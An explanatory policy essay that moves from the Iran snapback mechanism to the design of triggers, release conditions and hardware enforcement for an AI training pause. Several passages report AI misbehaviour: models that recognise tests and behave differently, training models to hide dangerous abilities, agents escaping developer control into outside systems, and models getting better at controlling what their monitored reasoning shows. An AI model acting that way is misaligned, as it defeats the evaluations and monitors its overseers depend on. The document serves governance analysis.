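If Iran violated the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA) after the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, the Council would normally have needed a new resolution to restore them, which Russia or China could have vetoed. *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) explains how Resolution 2231 avoided this. Any JCPOA participant could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions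 lifted. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

A single permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that others could use the same device against the American veto. Sievers and Daws thought this unlikely, because the Council would have to create any such mechanism by an ordinary resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia and China had given up their own protection by voting for Resolution 2231.

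### The disputed American attempt

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018. In August 2020 it tried to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to end in October, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days after the vote, on 20 August, the United States invoked the snapback (Just Security, 2020).

American lawyers argued that the United States could still start the process after leaving the deal. They said Resolution 2231 named the country as a participant, which gave it a "fixed right" to do so, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change a Council resolution (United Nations (2020)). The resolution's wording made this a serious argument, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected it, and the Council's president declined to act on the notice.

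The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but the UN and almost every other government acted as if they had not. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Although the clause could stop Russia and China from using their vetoes, it could not make anyone accept that the United States had the right to invoke it.

### The European notice of 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. The deal had allowed enrichment to 3.67%, but by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had been monitoring the sites.

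Britain, France and Germany would lose their right to restore the sanctions when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. Russia would also hold the Security Council's presidency in October, which mattered because the president might have to submit the draft resolution. The three governments offered a delay if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and they gave notice on 28 August.

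| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The three governments notify the Council, which starts the 30-day period |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections |
| 19 September | A draft to keep the sanctions lifted fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese draft to allow six more months fails by the same margin |
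| 28 September | The six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 reaches its original expiry date |

The Council's president had to submit the first draft because no member had submitted one within ten days, according to the draft's text on the Jewish Virtual Library. The draft won only four of the nine votes it needed to pass, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

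The Security Council did not determine that Iran had failed to perform its obligations, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) said it had. The clause required only that the three governments believe Iran was in serious breach and that the Council fail to pass a resolution. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* lists the old resolutions as back in force from 28 September.

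### Why Russia and China rejected the result

Opponents of the snapback argued that the three European governments had skipped the JCPOA's own dispute procedure. Any complaint had to start there, according to a letter circulated at the United Nations (2025). The governments replied that they had activated the procedure in January 2020, according to another United Nations document (2025). The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that they reportedly did so to save the deal. More than five years later, the two sides still disagreed about whether the procedure had been completed.

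Russia and China also argued that the Europeans had broken the deal by keeping sanctions in 2023 that they were due to lift. On 18 October the two countries joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the sanctions had not returned. They also resisted reviving the UN committee and expert panel that had once monitored the sanctions. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days of the deadline. Governments now disagreed about what international law required of them, and Iran could continue to trade with those that rejected the sanctions.

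The threat of sanctions may have helped produce the Cairo agreement, which came twelve days after the notice. But Iran had warned that a snapback would end the agreement, and it formally withdrew in November after the IAEA's board demanded more information. By then, inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but could not check the bombed ones or confirm where the enriched uranium was. The bombing had already stopped normal inspections, so the snapback did not cause this problem, but it removed one way to solve it.

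Talks did not recover quickly either. The United States and Iran resumed indirect negotiations in February 2026, without the Europeans, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. Blaming the snapback for the war would be unfair, but the Europeans had used their strongest means of pressure and got no new limits on Iran's programme.

### Drafting a similar clause for AI

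A snapback could help developers end a pause cautiously. Suppose several developers agree to resume large training runs, but the pause will return 30 days after a complaint unless the members vote to keep training. Each developer could then accept the risk of resuming more easily, because a rival could not block the pause from returning.

The agreement would have to define who may complain. Resolution 2231 listed participants by name and did not say what would happen if one left, which led to the dispute of 2020. A developer should lose the right to complain when it withdraws, and perhaps also when it breaks the limits itself, although an accused developer would then have a reason to make counter-accusations. Requiring two complainants would prevent one member from restoring the pause just to slow a competitor, but it would also make it harder to act on a real breach that only one member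 had noticed.

The clauses also required different amounts of evidence. Nobody disputed that 1 April 1937 had passed, whereas the members could not prove that a Japanese battleship existed, and Britain, France and Germany needed only a belief. Developers could avoid the problem of proving what is hidden by treating secrecy as a breach in itself, for example if a data centre turned inspectors away for ten days. That would be simpler than treating silence as evidence of a particular ship, as Hull tried to do with Japan. Without such a rule, an adjudicator would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

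A long waiting period gives the parties time to find a compromise, as the naval powers did in 1938, but a developer could make considerable progress on a training run in three months. The agreement could require the accused developer to suspend the disputed run while the others talked. It should also avoid an expiry date like the one in Resolution 2231, which meant the Europeans had to restore the sanctions or lose the power to do so. If their right to complain had renewed automatically while the dispute was unresolved, the Europeans could have waited to see whether inspections resumed.

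An automatic clause would not make an unwilling party stop. Russia and China voted for the snapback clause in 2015 but rejected its use ten years later. The sanctions also depended on governments to enforce them. If China thought an American complaint was improper, its developers would probably keep training whatever the voting rules were. A consequence that the complaining side could carry out alone, such as stopping chip exports, might be more useful.

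The clause should also leave something to negotiate after someone uses it. Under Resolution 2231, all six earlier resolutions returned together, and lifting them again would take an ordinary resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran therefore had little hope of quick relief in return for a small concession, such as access to one site. The budget sequester, by contrast, let Congress restore money a year or two at a time. An AI agreement could lower the permitted size of training runs in stages after a breach and raise it again as the developer let inspectors in.

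## What should set off an AI pause, and what should end it?

Inspectors can check some triggers for an AI pause, such as a date or a count of computing operations, without much argument, but these don't show that a model is dangerous. Tests and incidents are better evidence of danger, but people can dispute them for weeks. The naval powers of the 1930s faced a similar difference between triggers. They could easily agree that 1 April 1937 had passed, but they could not prove that Japan was building an oversized battleship.

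The table compares six candidates. A safety case (last row) is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

| Trigger | What someone measures | How soon it can act | Who measures it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Ability to do something dangerous, such as break into a network | During or after training | The developer or an outside evaluator | Test late, test weakly, or train the model to hide the ability |
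| Serious incident | Harm, or an escape from the developer's control | After the event | Whoever notices, often the developer | Report late or call it minor |
| Training compute | FLOP used in a run | Before the run starts | The developer, a cloud provider or an inspector | Split the run or use more efficient methods |
| Rate of progress | Prediction error or benchmark scores over time | After several models | The developer or a research group | Choose favourable data or keep the best model secret |
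| Automation of AI research | How much research AI leads, or how much it speeds research up | Months after the change | Mostly the developer | Put a person nominally in charge |
| Missed deadline | Whether a treaty or an approved safety case exists | On the date | Anyone | Stall, or produce an empty document |

### Failed tests

A test can measure danger fairly directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates indicates how much the model would help a real attacker.

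Test results can be very imprecise. METR, an independent evaluator in Berkeley, measures a model's "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. If an agreement had required a pause at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached it. A month or so later, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

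An agreement therefore has to specify what happens when a test gives no clear answer. In August, OpenAI cautiously treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule the danger out. Companies usually justify a release by showing that a model's risk is below some upper limit, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that they are losing the means to show this. Under a rule like OpenAI's, more and more models would set off a pause simply because the tests had become too easy for them.

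### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2023, proposes a scheme for the whole industry based on failed tests. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with any similar models.
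3. The other developers are notified and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are met.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back the failed model and similar ones from release, stop publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already in use. Developers can't restrict access to a model once anyone can download it, so Alaga and Schuett say participants should not release frontier models for download. Under these restrictions, a developer's customers could lose a product because a competitor's model had failed a test. This gives every developer a reason to argue that its own model isn't "similar", a word the paper doesn't define.

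Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. A developer could avoid a pause by not running the tests, although a whistleblower might expose it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. If the agreement is a binding contract, the others could sue a developer that ignores it. In the third, a single auditor runs the tests and tells all the participants when any model fails, so a developer can't hide a bad result. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, and a regulator could fine any developer that refused.

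None of the versions specifies what score counts as a failure. The paper calls for a very high threshold, because a pause is so disruptive, but also for tests that miss as few dangerous models as possible. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the experts might have agreed much less about what was "sufficiently dangerous".

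### How often would a test be wrong?

Suppose developers train ten frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. A test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. In an average year, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models (90% of one) and 0.9 safe ones (10% of nine), so about half of the pauses it triggers will be needless.

Under coordinated pausing, one developer's false alarm stops every developer. If five developers each test a safe model, and each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one fails and all five developers stop unnecessarily.

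Developers could pause only when a model fails two independent tests. If the second test is as accurate as the first, the chance of a false alarm in a round drops to about 5%, and only one pause in ten is needless. But the two tests together catch just 81% of dangerous models, so one would be missed about every five years, compared with every ten years under a single test. If the second test is slow, developers could pause briefly after a failed first test while evaluators run the second, so that a dangerous model would not be training or in use in the meantime.

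The results also depend on how many of the models are dangerous. If five of the ten were, the single test would produce 4.5 justified pauses a year and 0.5 needless ones. A trigger that seems too sensitive today may be about right once most frontier models are capable of serious harm.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to match what the evaluator appears to want. If dangerous models did this often enough to cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%, almost two-thirds of pauses would be needless and a dangerous model would pass every other year. A second test would not help much if the model recognised it too.

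Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores can help a company choose between two models. But applying a pause trigger set at, say, one violation in a thousand requires knowing the actual rate in real use.

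Tests also become easier for models to recognise. OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. An agreement that names a particular test will soon be out of date, so it should instead let an adjudicator replace tests.

Recent results from Anthropic show the difficulty. Its automated misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cautioned that this result is harder to interpret because larger models are more aware of being tested, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

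### Serious incidents

A pause triggered by an incident doesn't depend on predicting what a model could do, because the model has already done it. OpenAI paused in July and September after escapes that its rules had not listed as triggers. A written incident trigger might require a pause whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside its developer's control.

The obvious drawback is that the harm happens before the pause. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity about a week after its agents began running code inside Hugging Face. A future escape might do far more damage in a week, and a pause in training would not recover an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

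An incident trigger also discourages developers from looking for incidents. If every escape means a month without training, a company gains by monitoring its agents less closely or describing an escape as a minor fault. A much longer pause for concealing an incident would reduce this temptation, as would letting victims and outside security firms report incidents. The agreement could also let developers report near misses without pausing, since they would soon report very few if each report led to a pause.

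### Training compute

A FLOP limit can trigger a pause before a dangerous model exists, because engineers estimate a training run's compute when they plan it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. (The next section covers the problems with enforcing such a limit.) However, a run's compute has become a poor guide to what the model can do.

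In December 2026, in a response to OpenAI, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, his colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

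Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. Developers generally keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders cannot check whether he is right.

Any fixed compute limit will become outdated. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. An agreement could lower its limit on the same schedule, but after enough reductions the limit would cover computers owned by universities and ordinary businesses, and somebody would eventually ignore it. A compute limit is better for deciding which training runs need inspection than for deciding which models are dangerous.

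### Limits based on progress

A limit could instead track how good models are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

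He suggests that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is a conditional commitment in which reaching the limit triggers the pause and reaching the milestone ends it. Unlike a FLOP limit, it would also account for better algorithms.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

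| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. It could also lead developers who could not improve pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its designers wanted.

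Pachocki concedes that loss does not capture this later stage and that laboratories use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. A developer could exploit this by choosing test data that made its model look worse than it was. Still, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought loss was a much better measure than compute alone, because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

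An agreement could also require a pause when AI progress suddenly speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, starting that October. If the rule had required a pause when progress sped up by 50%, Epoch's index would have triggered one but METR's time horizons would not have. Analysts also need results from several models to tell whether the trend has changed or one model is unusually good, and by then developers may be training the next generation.

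Kaplan favours combining benchmark scores taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. The combination would be harder to game than loss alone. But it would leave more room for argument when the measures disagreed, unless the agreement specified how many had to cross a threshold.

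### Automated research and a speed limit

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that, by the company's count, Claude had led 26% of its AI research since August and taken some part in over 90%. A rule that triggered a pause when AI led 50% of research would be only as precise as its definition of "led". For example, a company could stay below the threshold by having an employee approve each of its AI's plans.

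The effect on speed is harder to disguise but also harder to measure. METR concluded from an investigation at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

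Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar the use of any new model that advances the frontier for research on its successors for a fixed time, so it doesn't require measuring automation. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

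Suppose a company takes 60 days to train each model and needs the latest one to develop the next. Without a wait, it could produce about six generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about five, and a 90-day wait to between two and three. If AI research became fully automatic, the 90-day wait would make a real difference, while Anthropic's present 14-day rule would make a small one. The previous model could continue its research during either wait.

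Developers could also exploit the definitions, for example by releasing many small improvements and claiming that none advanced the frontier. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company itself decides which work counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem for limits on compute. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, but it would leave no compute for safety research.

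### Missed deadlines

A deadline for a treaty requires no measurement of AI. The history of such deadlines suggests that their main weakness is stalling by parties that like the default outcome. Negotiators who dislike that outcome can also sign an empty agreement to avoid it.

A deadline for a safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe before training it further or using it internally. Inconclusive test results then count against the developer instead of allowing training to continue. But a regulator still has to judge the case. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. A deadline would achieve little if developers only had to submit a safety case, and if they also needed approval, its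 effect would depend on who gave it.

### Should a pause wait for evidence of danger?

During a 2023 debate over whether to halt AI development, supporters of a conditional pause argued for stopping when tests showed danger rather than at once. They said safety researchers would then have more powerful models to study. Governments would have clearer evidence, so the pause might last longer. They also expected more people to support a conditional pause, since few want to build a clearly dangerous system and nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

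Supporters acknowledged that a conditional pause has two of the same drawbacks as an immediate one. Less careful rivals could catch up, and progress might speed up afterwards as developers used the chips and ideas they had accumulated. Supporters thought these drawbacks were worth accepting once a model looked dangerous. They also thought a low enough trigger, such as an agent passing ten of an evaluator's tasks, could make the risk of stopping too late very small.

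Critics replied that the trigger might come before anyone was ready to act on it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and even a law may not take effect until months after it passes. These delays are a good reason to write the agreement early, but they do not determine when the pause should start. A conditional agreement could put inspectors, legal powers and tests in place long before the trigger occurs.

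A badly chosen trigger is a more serious problem. OpenAI's capability threshold for halting development was too high to prevent the Hugging Face incident. On the other hand, in Amodei's view, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, which supports waiting to pause. That argument is weaker in late 2026, when models can break into real systems and researchers have plenty of worrying behaviour to study.

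Some critics go further and say that the conditions for a pause have already been met. They argue that a cautious developer in 2020 might have promised to stop if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made that promise and pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed.

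The argument relies on hindsight. Someone who wrote such a threshold in 2020 might have assumed that only a far more powerful AI would behave this way, and might reasonably have revised the threshold after seeing a weak chatbot do so. But a company that revises every threshold when its models get close will never pause. Developers could guard against this by allowing changes only before a model comes near a threshold, or only with an outside adjudicator's consent.

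### When should training resume?

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a fixed date. A rival can plan around a 90-day pause and may agree to it more readily than to an open-ended one. But the date may arrive before anyone has fixed the problem.

Amodei would let a qualified agency extend his proposed waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, since nobody has a plan for overseeing its officials (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). A limit on the number of extensions, or a right of appeal to a court, would partly answer his objection.

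Anthropic's delay to pretraining lasts at least six weeks, and the company can extend it. The blog Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin in January. It concedes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

A safety threshold ends the pause when its purpose has been met. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software or people read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kaplan agrees that the present method is weakening. Stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked. "A successor" is too vague a condition for ending a pause, so developers might instead require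 a monitor to catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that outside testers hide in a model's work, while raising few false alarms.

A release test needs different questions from the test that started the pause, because a developer could train its model to pass a test it has already seen. It also needs a limit on retries. In the earlier example, a dangerous model fails nine times out of ten, so with five independent attempts it has a 41% chance of passing at least once.

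Under coordinated pausing, the parties must also decide whether everyone waits for the developer whose model failed. If everyone waits, that developer controls its rivals' schedules and may be in no hurry. Letting each developer resume when its own model meets the threshold would be fairer, though the first to do so would gain a lead.

Some release conditions are impossible to meet. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The administration said that Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to repair code, which revealed the security flaws it was repairing. He argued that no developer could remove that ability without removing much of the model's programming skill.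 The models were still offline a week later. The government had set the trigger, judged whether it had occurred and chosen the release condition, so Anthropic could only negotiate.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, sets a much higher bar. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The demand for public support reflects the fact that people outside the industry would share the risk. But the statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure the public's view. A treaty could set a procedure, such as approval by four-fifths of an appointed panel and then by a vote in each national legislature.

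Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's proposal would instead let companies move on to more advanced models whenever they met mandatory safety thresholds.

If resuming requires everyone's consent, any party can prolong the pause indefinitely, much as a single veto can keep the sanctions on Iran in place. A developer that had fallen behind, or was profiting from its existing models, might want to do this. Under the opposite rule, where everyone must agree to continue the pause, a party that wants to resume can withhold its consent and wait for the term to run out.

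As a compromise, the parties could change the default over time. A pause might renew automatically every three months for the first year unless the adjudicator certified that developers had met the threshold. After that, it would lapse unless a majority voted to keep it. Supporters would have a year to do the safety work, and opponents would know that one veto could not prolong the pause indefinitely.

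However the pause ends, lifting every limit at once could set off a burst of progress. The agreement could instead raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, require tests after each step, and keep the limit where it was if a model failed.

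## Can a stop to training runs be verified and carried out automatically?

A developer can stop its own training run within minutes, but it is much harder to prove to a rival in another country that the run has stopped and no other has started. By December 2026 nobody had built a system that could halt runs in two countries automatically, although some of the parts existed and researchers had designed many of the others.

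### From the order to the halted run

Suppose an international agency decides that company A's latest training run has become dangerous. Treaties bind states, so the order to pause would normally go to A's government, which would pass it to the company and to any cloud provider whose chips A rents. A's engineers would save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the state of its training, and then end the job. Developers already save checkpoints regularly because chips often fail during long runs. When the pause ended, A could continue from the checkpoint and lose very little work.

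Someone has to guard the checkpoint in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research prototype involved. An agreement could go further by requiring the checkpoint to be encrypted with two keys, one of them held by the agency. That would not protect against the use of copies made before the order. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks it could be infeasible for a state to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, since the largest downloadable ones take up only about a terabyte. Inspectors therefore need to watch the chips as well as the file. Continuing the run would take thousands of chips, but a finished model can be used with only a few, so an order that arrives after training ends is much harder to enforce.

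The order also has to specify what A's chips may do during the pause. The obvious use is serving customers with existing models. An analyst quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) expected no "material slowdown" in growth if companies did only that. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* turns this into a rule that the US government could impose with little preparation. Developers would be allowed to use their computing power only for outside customers and would have to leave any spare capacity idle. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check the records, supported by interviews and whistleblower protections.

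The forecasters' proposal identifies several loopholes. A developer could stockpile training data for later, or have an outside firm use its models to produce data and send it back. The proposal would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. The rule would also stop safety experiments that need many chips. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's delay to pretraining was looser because smaller research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time.

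Finally, the others have to learn that A has stopped, especially if they have promised to stop once it does. In 2026 rivals had only the companies' announcements to rely on. Inspectors could visit the data centre, compare its power use and network traffic with what A says it is doing, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, A could switch the chips off and let them confirm that the power stayed off. Barnett treats switching off the chips as a last resort because it also ends A's income from customers.

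### A treaty with two thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets limits that depend on the size of a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
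| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval, and the agency may monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless two-thirds of the executive council allow an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same exception |

Before a run in the middle range, the agency would receive the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. If it did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend that deadline. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe. A government that discovered a run above the upper limit would have to report and halt it.

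The prohibition would apply without a new decision, but officials would decide whether to pause a run in the middle range. The draft sets no measurable condition for lifting a pause, so a developer could not know in advance what would allow its run to restart. The developer could appeal only through its government, and the draft's right of appeal concerns delays in approval.

The limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a maximum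 for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

MIRI's researchers admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

### Putting the stop inside the chips

Inspectors can be slow, and a government can expel them. Several designs would have the hardware enforce the limit instead.

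| Mechanism | How it would stop a run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | The operator disconnects the chips while inspectors watch | Possible now |
| FLOP cap | Hardware blocks work beyond a set number of operations | Proposed |
| Offline licensing | A chip needs a signed digital permit and stops when it runs out | Proposed |
| Fixed sets | Chips exchange data quickly only within a small group | Proposed |
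| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of circuits on each chip check for permission | Design for future chips |
| Throttling | A trusted signal slows the chip's memory | Tested in simulation |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes the caps, licences and fixed sets in its "pause button". Licensing comes closest to an automatic commitment. If every chip needed a new permit each month, the agency could stop a run by not issuing permits, and the developer would have to persuade it to issue them.

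An automatic stop could fail in two ways. If chips stop whenever a permit doesn't arrive, a broken server or a cyberattack could shut down services that hospitals and businesses depend on. If chips keep working until they receive a stop signal, a developer who wants to cheat can block it. A permit system could limit the damage from an outage by controlling only large groups of connected chips.

Whoever issues the permits could also abuse them. China would have good reason not to buy chips that the United States could switch off during a dispute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could require approval from several parties to run, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes an open design whose rules governments would set and update together. Shared control could still be abused. If the United States and China must both approve continued use, either can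 shut down the other's AI industry, and if both must approve a stop, a country that is breaking the agreement can veto it. An independent third body with a casting vote might help if the two countries could agree on one.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that switching off a whole chip disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, restricting parts of its memory system to an eighth of their normal performance slowed AI work by up to 80%. A slowdown gives people time to investigate an alarm, so a false alarm does less harm. But the simulated chip was running existing models, not training new ones, and a developer could offset an 80% slowdown by using five times as many chips.

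All these designs except cutting the power would also take time to put in place. Developers own millions of chips without the new hardware, and an agreement would have to rely on people to monitor those chips.

### Could a cheat hide the chips?

A training run involves no event that outsiders can detect as they can a missile test. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the chips they know about, shutting them down if necessary, and could track new ones because so few companies make them. As the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two measures.

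The table gives the capacity of hidden sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The times are based on each H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
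| 100 | 9–10 months | 79 years | A container with ordinary cooling |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9–10 months | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | A site that is difficult to conceal |

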